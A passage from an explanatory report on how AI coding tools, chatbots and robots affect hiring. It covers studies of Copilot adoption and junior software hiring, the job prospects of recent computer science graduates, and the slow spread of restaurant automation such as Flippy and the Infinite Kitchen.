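| Workforce afterwards | 1,200 | 1,040 |
| **Change in workforce** | **+9%** | **+2%** |

Raymond and Dillon found that after November 2022, technical hiring at firms that eventually adopted AI coding tools fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%. An economist could therefore conclude that AI had eliminated jobs or created them, depending on whether they compared hiring or headcount.

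### Contract reviews as a push to adopt

A fair test needs firms that adopted Copilot for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, so Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. At a large firm, lawyers, security specialists and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before developers can install it. These people already meet about once a year to review the firm's contract with GitHub, so that is the easiest time to add Copilot. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore buy it more easily than a firm that had to wait until November.

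Raymond and Dillon used the review dates as they stood in December 2022, just before the corporate launch, which they date to January 2023. They compared firms that had reached their review with firms that had not, using hiring figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements.

The reviews sped up adoption. Twelve months after a review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Firms do not seem to have timed their purchases in anticipation of the review. About 4% of those without Copilot bought it in each month before the review, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

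Firms with early reviews were also very similar to those with late reviews in industry, earlier hiring and share of software engineers. The early firms were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the year. Allowing large and small firms to follow different trends barely changed the main hiring estimate.

### From 7.6% to 29%

Twelve months after a review, firms' hiring for eight technical roles, from software engineers to cybersecurity engineers, was 7.6% lower than at firms that had not yet had one. That average includes many firms whose behaviour the review did not change, because they already had Copilot or still didn't want it. If about 20% of firms adopted Copilot because of the review, and they account for the whole difference, their hiring must have fallen by about 38%, five times the average.

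That division is only approximate. Percentages can't be scaled up this way, as five times a 30% fall would be 150%, so Raymond and Dillon work with logarithms:

effect of adoption = change in log hiring after a review ÷ rise in the share of firms with Copilot

They also calculate the effect from both monthly data, which gives the 7.6%, and quarterly data, which gives their headline figure of 29%.

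| | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log hiring after a year | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| Rise in the share of firms with Copilot | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Change divided by rise | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| **Fall in hiring at firms that adopted because of the review** | **34%** | **29%** |

The last row converts the logarithms back into percentages. In the quarterly data, for example, e^−0.34 is 0.71, which is a fall of 29%.

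Both figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% estimate runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it includes zero. The 7.6% estimate is better supported because its interval, from just under 0.5% to about 14%, excludes zero, but its quarterly counterpart is not statistically significant. There is reasonable evidence that firms hired less after their reviews, but the evidence for any particular estimate of Copilot's effect is much weaker.

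A firm that made the average 55 technical hires a quarter would make about 39 after a 29% fall. It would still have nearly as many technical staff, because a year's hires are a small part of the total. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical headcount was 1.6% lower a year after a review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They also found no clear rise in separations, and their data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Firms had about 14% fewer technical vacancies open, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The vacancies did not stay open noticeably longer, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and were not simply struggling to find them.

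### What the method assumes

The method works only if hiring at firms with early and late review dates would have followed the same path without the reviews. It also assumes that no review delayed a firm's purchase of Copilot, and that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. This last assumption would fail if, for example, managers reviewed contracts and cut recruitment budgets at the same time of year.

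To test for this, Raymond and Dillon moved each review back a year, to before Copilot's launch, and checked whether hiring fell after these pretend reviews. It did not fall significantly, but they could follow firms for only two quarters after the pretend reviews, and most of the fall after the real ones came later. Technical hiring was about 3% lower two quarters after the pretend reviews and 5% lower two quarters after the real ones, and neither figure is statistically significant. The test is more reassuring about junior software engineers, whose hiring showed no sign of falling after the pretend reviews.

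Accountants are a better check because a general hiring freeze or budget cut should have reduced accountant hiring too. Instead, it was about 4% higher a year after the reviews, though that difference could be chance. Hiring also held up in technical roles that involve little coding, where a freeze across the whole IT department should have reduced it.

The calculation also assumes that the effect depends on whether a firm has Copilot, not how long it has had it. This is harder to believe, because firms need time to give licences to their staff and change how they work. Hiring began to fall about five months after the reviews, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect of adoption grows with time. They also apply only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. Firms that bought it without one may have reacted differently.

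### Which jobs firms stopped filling

Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions on LinkedIn and estimate what share of each role consisted of writing, testing, explaining and repairing code. They used only jobs that had started before Copilot's launch. The shares ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and physical products.

Hiring fell for juniors in coding-heavy roles, but neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted the decline by itself. Among juniors, the estimates are negative in all four of the roles with the most coding and positive in the other four. Experienced workers show no such pattern. The estimates below are for firms that adopted because of the review, a year later, with the intervals converted to percentages.

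| | Change in hiring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon describe hiring in the last two groups as unaffected, but the intervals include large effects in either direction. Their comparison across all eight roles is more convincing because it uses more data. Junior hiring fell relative to experienced hiring significantly more in the coding-heavy roles than in the other roles.

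Adoption also changes which roles juniors start in. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon calculate that adoption reduces this share to 52%, though they give no confidence interval. A graduate who would have joined such a firm to write applications might therefore have better prospects in cybersecurity or infrastructure.

The "junior" category covers more than new graduates. Although it includes interns and trainees, junior software engineers had finished their bachelor's degree an average of 4.8 years before starting the job, based on profiles that give a date. The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence about people in their first months after university, who could have done better or worse.

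Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. Recruits to these positions were about 1.3 years further past their first degree, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms filled about 13% fewer of these positions with outsiders, while the number they filled with their own staff did not clearly change. The qualifications of junior recruits did not detectably change. These results fit the idea that coding assistants make judgment and knowledge of a firm's systems more valuable. They also show again that helping novices work faster does not necessarily make firms want more of them.

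Copilot could also have made it easier to move work abroad, for instance by helping distant teams understand a firm's code. Raymond and Dillon looked at firms with staff in India, the most common offshore location, and found no sign of this. A year after the reviews, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firms' home countries. The estimate for India is so imprecise that hiring there could have fallen or risen by a third.

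### How much of the hiring slump was Copilot's doing?

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring at the firms fell from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. Copilot's estimated share of that fall depends on which firms the estimates apply to. It is 10% if the average effect of a review applied to every firm, and 19% if Raymond and Dillon count only the adoption that the reviews caused. It rises to 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review.

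Even by the highest figure, about half the slump had other causes, such as expensive borrowing and the end of the hiring boom. Raymond and Dillon present the figures as illustrations, and the underlying estimates are too imprecise to show which figure is most accurate.

The firms employ about 38% of American programmers, but they are also unusually large and old, with an average of 8,284 employees and an average age of 47 years. A start-up might respond to cheaper programming by building more software and hiring more people to do it. The main estimates cover only the first year after a review, and the data end in June 2025, so they reflect the effect of coding assistants, not of the agents that followed. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Microsoft's commercial interest does not clearly favour either result, since fewer junior hires would be bad publicity but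 the savings could attract customers.

The results also do not measure the effect on the whole economy. Engineers these firms did not hire may have found work at smaller companies. But if Copilot helps adopters take customers from their rivals, jobs may disappear at firms that never bought it.

### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied many more firms and all kinds of junior work, but had nothing like the contract reviews. They count a US firm as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone hired to bring generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms had done so.

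According to the May 2026 revision of the study, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the end of 2022. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The junior decline came from reduced hiring, since fewer juniors left these firms than before.

Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopting firms hired four fewer juniors per quarter, or about 80% of the earlier average. That percentage is misleading because the average, about five hires, covers all firms, and adopters are roughly five times as large as the rest. Adopters made about 30 hires a quarter, around half of them juniors, so four fewer is closer to a quarter of their own junior hiring.

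Firms chose whether to adopt, so, as in the earlier comparison, adopters may have differed from other firms in ways that affected junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked for this in several ways. Junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. They also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter and again found a fall of about 9%. When they aligned firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement, they found no gap in junior employment before that date and an 8% fall over the next eight quarters. Before 2022, adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest rate changes, though no changes in those years resembled the increases that followed.

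These checks make it less likely that the technology slump explains the result, but a firm planning to reorganise might decide both to recruit an AI specialist and to hire fewer juniors. The advertisement would then be a sign of a broader change of strategy, which may be only partly due to what AI can do.

The decline began in early 2023. Like the drop in hiring that Tucker found, it came too soon for automation to explain easily. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, because not recruiting someone is cheaper than dismissing them later, but they can't test this directly. If they are right, some of the lost jobs could return at firms that expected too much of AI.

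### No difference between Danish workplaces

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against AI as the cause. It links surveys of workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, to official records of jobs, earnings and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

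As in the United States, early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations, but it had fallen no more at workplaces where the employer encouraged chatbot use than elsewhere. These employers had not changed the mix of people they hired or lost, even where they also supplied their own chatbot and trained staff to use it. Workers who used chatbots had much the same earnings and hours as those who didn't, and the data rule out average effects above 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

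The decline was no worse where people used AI more, although it should have been if AI were replacing beginners. This suggests that an occupation's exposure to AI may be a proxy for something else that harmed young workers, such as the spread of remote work. That is a serious problem for studies that infer AI's effect from exposure scores alone.

The Danish comparison has weaknesses too. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, about 40% of workers had still used one at work. Even where employers provided encouragement, tools and training, only 28% of workers used one daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, so employers may have had little reason yet to hire fewer people. Danish employers, like American ones, also chose whether to adopt. If those that encouraged chatbots would have grown faster than the others anyway,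 that growth could hide a loss of junior jobs.

### Rewriting the job

Employers can also keep a job and change what it involves. For *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) had a language model list the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge how much AI could speed up each task. This gives each advertisement its own score for exposure to AI, whereas most studies give every job in an occupation the same score.

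Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise. Suppose that half of all advertisements are for developers, with a score of 0.6, and half are for support staff, with a score of 0.4. The average is 0.5. Later, developers make up only 40% of advertisements, and employers have rewritten the support jobs so that they score 0.3. The average is now 0.42, a fall of 0.08:

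- The shift from developers to support staff would have lowered the average by 0.02 without any rewriting.
- Rewriting the support jobs would have lowered it by 0.05 without any shift.
- The remaining 0.01 comes from combining the two, because employers rewrote the kind of job that was becoming more common.

In the actual job advertisements from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, shifts between jobs account for 52% of the decline in exposure, rewriting for 39.5%, and the combination of the two for 8.5%. Shifts between jobs account for about 71% of the decline among senior jobs, while all three contributed substantially among junior jobs.

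Wang and colleagues don't know which employers used AI, so they can't show that AI caused these changes. The technology slump alone would have reduced the number of advertisements for developers, which would have caused some of the shift between jobs. It is less obvious why high interest rates would lead employers to remove tasks exposed to AI from the jobs that remained. Hosseini and Lichtinger also link the rewriting of job advertisements to AI adoption. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements relative to those of other firms, but not in their senior ones. The change in junior advertisements is only marginally statistically significant.

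A stable number of junior vacancies can therefore hide a change in what employers expect of graduates. An employer advertising for a junior developer in 2025 may want less routine coding and more of the work that people used to learn after a year or two in the job.

### Why the results differ

| | What counts as adoption | Why some firms adopted and others did not | Result for junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|
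| Raymond and Dillon | Buying Copilot | Partly the date of a contract review | About 40% fewer junior software engineers hired |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising for an AI integrator | The firm's own choice | Junior employment down about 9% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Encouraging staff to use chatbots | The employer's own choice | No additional decline |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A large cut in hiring hardly changes total employment within a year. Raymond and Dillon estimate a 1.6% fall in technical headcount, which would be hard to detect in figures for earnings or hours that are accurate to within 2%. This does not fully explain why their results differ from the Danish ones, because Humlum and Vestergaard also examined hiring and early-career workers separately.

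The choice of tool probably matters more. Copilot does a large part of a junior software engineer's job, whereas a general chatbot helps a teacher or clerk with scattered tasks. Raymond and Dillon found no fall in accountant hiring either. Both results would make sense if AI had so far reduced junior hiring mainly in jobs that consist largely of coding. Denmark's labour laws are a less likely explanation, since Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones.

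Hosseini and Lichtinger found losses across a wider range of junior jobs, but their method is the most likely to exaggerate AI's effect. Firms that advertise for an AI integrator are a small and unusually committed group, and they may have been reorganising in other ways. For software engineers, the contract reviews provide better evidence, because a firm's review date has little to do with its strategy.

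All three sets of employment records end by mid-2025, too early to show much about coding agents. Chen and Stratton's records do cover agents and show stable total employment, but firms could have hired fewer junior recruits and more experienced ones without changing the total.

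## How are recent computer science graduates doing?

Recent computer science graduates are more likely than most graduates to be unemployed, but those who find work usually get a well-paid job that requires a degree. The classes that graduated after ChatGPT's release have had a noticeably worse start than the ones just before them. Payroll data by occupation shows only part of this, because it doesn't count graduates who never get a programming job as programmers. Researchers have to follow graduates by degree to find out what happens to them.

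### How the Census study scores majors

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, follows American graduates by linking records of bachelor's degrees to records of employment and earnings, so it includes graduates who ended up working in cafés or shops.

They score a major by the occupations its graduates entered before ChatGPT. Each occupation's exposure score counts in proportion to the share of graduates who went into it. Suppose that 70% of a major's graduates become software developers (exposure 0.6), 20% become managers (0.5) and 10% work in shops (0.2). The major's score is

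0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.54

If 90% of nursing graduates become nurses (AI exposure 0.2) and 10% become managers (0.5), the nursing degree has an exposure score of only 0.23. These numbers are invented, but the real ranking is similar. Computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors, and nursing and education are among the least, according to *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026).

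Orr and colleagues sort the majors into ten groups by exposure to AI and keep the groups fixed. If they had updated the scores every year, a major whose graduates were increasingly working in restaurants would have started to look safe from AI.

The choice of exposure score doesn't seem to matter much. In *Graduation Disruption*, McClure (2026) plotted the study's results using four scores, one of which reflects how people actually use Claude. On all four, more exposed majors generally did worse. Exceptions included intercultural and international studies, where graduates' outcomes worsened even though the major wasn't especially exposed.

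### A worse start after ChatGPT

In the tenth of majors most exposed to AI, employment just after graduation fell by five percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption* (2026). Graduates counted as employed if they had any job during the quarter after graduation. Hill's *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026) explains that the study measures whether outcomes for exposed majors have worsened relative to those for less exposed ones since 2022.

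*College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) reports a 13% fall in full-quarter earnings, which leaves out graduates with no job. If the share of a class finding work straight away also fell, say from 80% to 75%, and those without a job count as earning nothing, average earnings across the whole class would fall by about 18%, because (0.75 ÷ 0.80) × 0.87 is about 0.82.

About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, and the other half from a shift into lower-paying industries such as restaurants and retail. That shift need not involve many people. For example, if 80 of every 100 graduates earned $70,000 at technology or professional firms and the other 20 earned $35,000 in shops and restaurants, the average would be $63,000. If 12 of the 80 moved to the lower-paid group, the average would drop to $58,800. If pay in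 both groups then fell by 6.7%, the average would be about $54,900, 13% below where it started.

Some computer science graduates surely do ring up groceries or clear tables, as Gioino imagines, but an employer's industry doesn't show what job a graduate does there. Someone who writes software for a supermarket chain can also count as working in retail.

Orr and colleagues compare the loss of earnings to the loss from graduating into a large recession. In past large recessions, new graduates earned about 10% less in their first year on average, and those with high-paying majors lost less than others. A 13% loss is therefore large for a group that includes computer science and engineering graduates, especially outside a recession.

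The gap narrows as graduates gain experience. Classes that graduated after ChatGPT's release have also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some accepted a poor first job and moved to a better one. Neither employment nor earnings fully recovered during the study period, but it was short. McClure's figures for individual majors compare 2022 with 2024, so even the first classes affected had little time to catch up.

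Older evidence on whether graduates recover from a poor start is mixed. Gioino reports that the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute found that, within a year of leaving university, 52% of graduates were in jobs that didn't require a degree, and that the share was still 45% a decade later. The New York Federal Reserve points out that such jobs are not always badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on. Both points are about graduates in general, and computer science graduates have been much less likely than most to be in these jobs.

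### How much of the loss is due to AI?

The Census study can't separate the effects of AI from those of the slump in technology hiring, because the industries that over-hired draw many of their workers from the majors most exposed to AI. The comparison also starts from 2022, when software job postings peaked, so almost any later class would look worse. Hill points out that earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, although they fell substantially further afterwards. He concludes that AI is probably making things worse for new graduates, but that it is unresolved how much of the damage AI has caused.

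The Census result also seems to conflict with the LinkedIn study by Frank and colleagues, in which graduates with more exposed curricula had very slightly higher first-job pay after ChatGPT. That study measured exposure by what courses taught rather than by where graduates used to work. It also relied on people's own profiles, and someone waiting tables while looking for a programming job may well leave the restaurant job off. Earnings records include that job, which makes them better evidence of how a whole class is doing.

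### Unemployment and underemployment by major

The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* is the usual source for comparing majors. It covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree, and its latest figures by major are for 2024. Unemployment that year was 7.0% for computer science, the fifth highest of 73 majors, and 7.8% for computer engineering, according to Ngo (2026) in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. Only anthropology, at 7.9%, had a higher rate than computer engineering. The rate for physics was 6.6%, according to Skinner in an article for SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation. The rate for all recent graduates was 5.6%.

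The Associated Press figure of around 7.1% combines computer science and computer engineering. Hollingsworth and Forster add that graduates in philosophy, art history and ethnic studies all have higher employment rates. However, employment rates include any job, whether in a café, a laboratory or a bank. Majors rank very differently by underemployment, which was below 20% for both computer science and computer engineering, 42% for recent graduates as a whole, and above 50% in 17 majors.

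Together, the two rates show what happens to every 100 graduates who want to work. The underemployment rate is a share of those with jobs, which in computer science means 93 of the 100.

| Of 100 graduates working or looking for work | Computer science | All majors |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| In a job that does not usually require a degree | under 18.6 | 39.6 |
| In a job that usually requires a degree | over 74.4 | 54.8 |

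In 2024, computer science graduates aged 22 to 27 were more likely than the average graduate to be unemployed, but also much more likely to be in a graduate job. The newest graduates were probably doing worse than the group as a whole, which included people who had found jobs during the hiring boom.

More recent figures exist only for graduates of all majors combined. In the third quarter of 2026, their unemployment rate fell to 5.2%, its lowest in more than a year, while underemployment rose slightly to 42.5%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026). In March 2019, their unemployment rate was 3.6%. The drop in unemployment in 2026 may mean that graduates were finding good jobs again, or that more of them were settling for worse ones.

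### Why pay is still high

Computer science has the highest starting pay of any bachelor's field. The National Association of Colleges and Employers, which surveys employers about graduate hiring, projected an average of $81,535 for the class of 2026, Ngo reports. The projection for master's graduates was $94,212. McClure found that computing majors still earn more than most others early in their careers, though they lost ground after 2022.

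High pay can itself keep unemployment up. Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the jobs site Glassdoor, told Business Insider that many computer science graduates are willing to wait for a suitable role because technology pays better than most industries. Waiting often earns them more. A graduate who takes a $50,000 job right away earns $100,000 over two years, while one who searches for six months and then starts at $81,535 earns about $122,000. But this works only if the better job turns up, and only for people who can afford six months without pay.

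Average starting pay also excludes graduates who get no offer, and it can rise simply because firms cut their lowest-paid junior jobs. The projected salary is therefore a reasonable guide to what a successful applicant might earn, but not to earnings across the whole class. This also explains how the projection can be so high despite the 13% fall in the Census data, which count earnings from every kind of job.

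### Why the Census result and the unemployment figures differ

Fairlie and Wu found no comparable deterioration in summer 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who were no longer in education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. This group's unemployment rate was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found no significant difference by exposure to AI.

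The 7.3% unemployment rate for graduates of all kinds can't be compared with the 7.0% rate for computer science graduates, because the 7.0% covers a wider age group and a whole year. Unemployment among young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The Census result covers the most exposed tenth of majors, whereas Fairlie and Wu's headline figure covers all graduates, including nurses and teachers. If the most exposed majors produce a tenth of all graduates, and their unemployment rose by the same five points that their employment fell, overall graduate unemployment would rise by only half a point (0.1 × 5). That change would be easy to miss in the rate Fairlie and Wu measured, which rose by 1.5 points between 2022 and 2024 and then fell by half a point.

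They also measure different things. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers average earnings in the Census data but does not raise unemployment.

Sample size matters as well. Fairlie and Wu used a household survey, in which the number of recent graduates is limited. For a sample of n people with an unemployment rate of 7.3%, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.073 × 0.927 ÷ n)

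With 1,000 graduates, the margin is 1.6 percentage points in either direction. If only 100 of them are in the most exposed group, that group's margin is 5.1 points, about as large as the fall in employment that Orr and colleagues report. The Census study covers far more people. It lists 142 majors with at least 1,000 graduates each between 2018 and 2022, so those majors alone account for at least 142,000 graduates.

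The test based on exposure to AI is even weaker, because the survey can't assign an occupation to graduates who have never had a job, and they are the people AI would be most likely to affect.

The Census study is the better evidence on the exposed majors themselves. Fairlie and Wu's results limit how far the trouble could have spread, because even their modest sample would have shown a large rise in unemployment across all graduates. Their data are also about two years newer, and they chose 2026 partly because they expected it to be the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to be visible. They found some evidence that unemployment in summer 2026 was related to how easily an occupation can be done remotely, which fits the argument that remote work has made it harder for beginners to find jobs.

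### Graduates who fare worse

The university a graduate attended seems to matter. In their study of firms that advertised for AI specialists, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranked universities and less among graduates of the most prestigious and lowest-ranked ones. The suggested explanation is that mid-ranked graduates are relatively expensive to hire but less skilled, on average, than those from the top universities. Firms that want the most skilled graduates will therefore pay for those from the top universities, while firms that want to save money can hire from lower-ranked ones.

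This result covers junior workers of all kinds, not just programmers, and those firms may have been reorganising for reasons other than AI. A degree from a strong university does not guarantee a job either. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, who graduated from Georgia Tech in industrial and systems engineering in May 2026. She had sent about 450 applications for entry-level data analyst jobs since September 2025, which led to about 19 interviews and, by August 2026, no offers.

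International students face an additional obstacle because they generally need an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B work visa to stay in the United States. Samir Khuller, who chairs the computer science department at Northwestern University, told the Associated Press that many of the smaller companies now hiring don't have large human resources departments with experience of these visas. The Trump administration is also seeking to raise the visa fee to more than $100,000, which is more than the average computer science graduate's first-year salary. A small firm with a choice of applicants would therefore have a strong reason to prefer one who doesn't need a visa.

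Collins Kibet, a computer science graduate from Kenya who studied at Southern New Hampshire University, sent hundreds of applications and got only a handful of interviews, mostly with AI bots. When the interviewer was a person, the tone changed once the employer learned about Kibet's visa. Kibet eventually started a software company. Cases like this don't show how common the problem is, and unemployment statistics help little because they don't count graduates who leave the country.

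### Who is hiring

Hollingsworth and Forster report that universities say most of their computer science graduates eventually find work, but large technology companies are hiring fewer of them. More of the jobs are at smaller businesses that want help working out what to do with AI. Staff who recruit employers for Georgia Tech's computing job fairs now approach a broader range of industries, and in 2026 a forestry company called them.

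When Jack Zemke was about to graduate from Tulane University, he had sent out hundreds of applications, with little response. He went to an engineering conference and talked about a group project, a search tool that used AI. An employee of a civil engineering firm told him the firm needed someone to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. Zemke worked there for a year before an AI start-up hired him in summer 2026.

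Such jobs are less of a change for the profession than they may seem, since most software developers already worked outside the well-known technology companies. However, a graduate who is the only programmer at an engineering or forestry firm has no senior developer to review their code, and so may learn less than a junior on an established software team. Smaller firms may also pay less, which could explain some of the fall in earnings that the Census study found within industries.

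Employers also expect more of new graduates. Nicholas Mattei, who teaches computer science at Tulane, said that companies want graduates who can start in something like a middle management role rather than as junior developers. According to Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, the industry wants people who can oversee AI tools and question their output, and experienced workers are more likely to have those skills. The association has urged companies to invest in entry-level workers, and Camp warns that if they don't, they will lack mid-career staff in a few years.

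Some universities are trying to provide that preparation themselves. Professors at Georgia Tech researched what the telecommunications company AT&T wanted from its interns and trained students for a month before their internships. The university plans to expand the program under the name "Bootcamp to Industry".

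## How fast are robots taking over work in restaurants, warehouses and shops?

Some computer science graduates who can't find programming work take jobs in restaurants and shops. Machines are taking over that work much more slowly than AI has taken over coding. The best-known kitchen robot, Flippy, was in use in at most 14 American restaurants at the end of 2025. Restaurants have automated ordering far more than cooking, and warehouses have automated more of their work than restaurants have.

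### What the machines do and what they leave to people

Flippy is a robot arm that moves along a rail above a row of fryers. Its cameras identify the food in each bin, and the arm lowers the basket into the oil and lifts it out when the time is up. The latest version fries and portions more than 40 foods, according to *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026). Staff still assemble the orders, clean the equipment and cook everything that isn't fried.

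Flippy's maker, the Californian company Miso Robotics, originally built it to turn burgers but moved it to the fryer because many more restaurants sell large amounts of fried food. Clamshell grills, which are simpler than a robot and cook both sides of a burger at once, were also already making flipping obsolete at McDonald's and other chains, as Reuters' *Even With Rising Wages, Robot Revolution Skips Restaurants* (2016) reported.

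The Infinite Kitchen is a machine that assembles salads and other bowls. Dispensers drop ingredients into each bowl as it turns and moves along a conveyor. The start-up Spyce developed the machine. The salad chain Sweetgreen bought Spyce and later sold the technology to the delivery company Wonder. Wonder's version handles 68 ingredients and makes up to 500 bowls an hour, according to Fast Casual's *Wonder debuts automated bowl-assembly system, plans Northeast and Texas expansion* (2026). It portions and assembles food that people have prepared, and staff finish each order.

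*Marc Lore’s robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Lore, the founder of Wonder, guesses a person can make 30 to 45 bowls an hour. At 500 an hour, the machine is at least eleven times as fast, but few restaurants could use all that speed. A restaurant that sells 400 bowls a day would keep it busy for 48 minutes. At 40 bowls an hour, people would need ten hours for the same 400 bowls, so the machine can save at most ten hours of assembly work a day, however fast it is. It has an extra advantage at lunchtime, when a restaurant might otherwise need five people on the line for an hour and have too little for them to do afterwards.

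Serving robots are wheeled stacks of trays that carry food from the kitchen to the table. Hollerbach's, a German restaurant in Sanford, Florida, began testing one called BellaBot in 2026 (McKenzie, 2026, *New BellaBot delivering food at Hollerbach's German Restaurant in Sanford*). The chain Chili's had serving robots in 51 restaurants by 2022. The robots save staff some walking, but people still load the trays, set and clear the tables, refill drinks and answer questions about the menu.

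Ordering kiosks are much more common. Customers enter their own orders, and an analyst quoted by Reuters in 2016 estimated that the kiosks could pay for themselves in two or three years. But when a restaurant takes orders faster, it needs people to cook the food faster, and restaurant operators told Reuters that the kiosks had moved jobs from the counter to the kitchen and delivery instead of eliminating them.

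AI drive-through ordering converts a customer's speech into an order on the restaurant's till. It is mostly software and can use the speakers and screens that restaurants already have, so it should spread faster than robot arms. But McDonald's ended a test at more than 100 restaurants in 2024. Taco Bell had the technology at more than 500 drive-throughs by August 2025, when the company told The Wall Street Journal that it was reconsidering where to use it. Noise, accents and pranks cause errors, so an employee has to be ready to take over. That employee is often taking payments and handing out food as well, so automating the ordering rarely removes a whole job.

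### Announcements and actual installations

Companies' announcements greatly overstate how many kitchen robots are in use. Miso Robotics' *Form 1-A POS* (2026), a document for prospective investors, lists 14 Flippy kitchen robots at the end of 2025, all at White Castle and a smaller customer, Insert Coin. There were 17 two years earlier, according to Rogelberg.

| Machine and place | Installed | Restaurants | Share |
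|---|---|---|---|
| Flippy, all US fast food | 14 | nearly 200,000 | under 0.01% |
| Flippy, White Castle | 13 at most | about 350 | under 4% |
| Infinite Kitchen, Sweetgreen | 32 | 281 | about 11% |

The figure of nearly 200,000 fast-food outlets comes from *Flippy, Sippy, and Chippy will serve you now* (Prakash, 2022). The Sweetgreen row combines Lore's count of machines in June 2026 with the number of restaurants at the end of 2025.

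According to Miso Robotics, White Castle announced in October 2023 that it intended to put Flippy robots in nearly a third of its restaurants, or about 115. More than two years later, it had about a ninth as many. Prakash reported that Jack in the Box planned to add Flippy at five to ten more locations by the end of 2023, but the chain removed its only robot in November 2025. The burger chain CaliBurger had removed its last one in December 2024.

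Yet Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (March 2026), which draws on a company press release, still named Jack in the Box among the chains where Miso had deployed Flippy. This was historically accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it for a list of current customers.

Kernel, a small vegan chain in New York started by Chipotle founder Steve Ells, tried to design a restaurant around a robot from the start. Staff prepared most of the food elsewhere, and a robot arm, conveyor belts and automated ovens mainly heated it. Within a year of opening, Kernel closed temporarily to rework the robot, then dropped it and became a sandwich shop. Restaurant Business' *Can restaurant robots work?* suggests that both the technology and the menu contributed. Kernel's chief operating officer said that the plant-based food lacked broad appeal, so the restaurant's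 failure isn't a clean test of the robot.

The pizza company Zume had the same idea, but in 2016 it expected each new location to cost $750,000 to $1 million, compared with $250,000 to $300,000 for a Domino's, according to Reuters. Zume shut down completely in 2023, and Miso bought its technology three years later, according to QSR Web's *Flippy maker Miso Robotics buys Zume IP to launch pizza automation* (2026).

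Sweetgreen has been more successful. Almost everything it sells comes in a bowl, so one machine, the Infinite Kitchen, can make most of the menu. When the machine was in 12 restaurants, it had lowered labour and food costs and increased sales by shortening queues, according to Restaurant Business. By June 2026 it was in 32 restaurants.

Sweetgreen nevertheless sold the business behind the machine to Wonder for $186.4 million. Sweetgreen's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that it received $100 million in cash and the rest as a stake in Wonder. Sweetgreen can still buy the machines, and its chief executive said the deal would lower operating costs and strengthen the balance sheet. The company lost $27.4 million from operations in the second quarter of 2026 and needed the money, so the sale is poor evidence that the machine doesn't work. But it shows that the profits from using a machine in some restaurants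 may not cover the cost of developing it.

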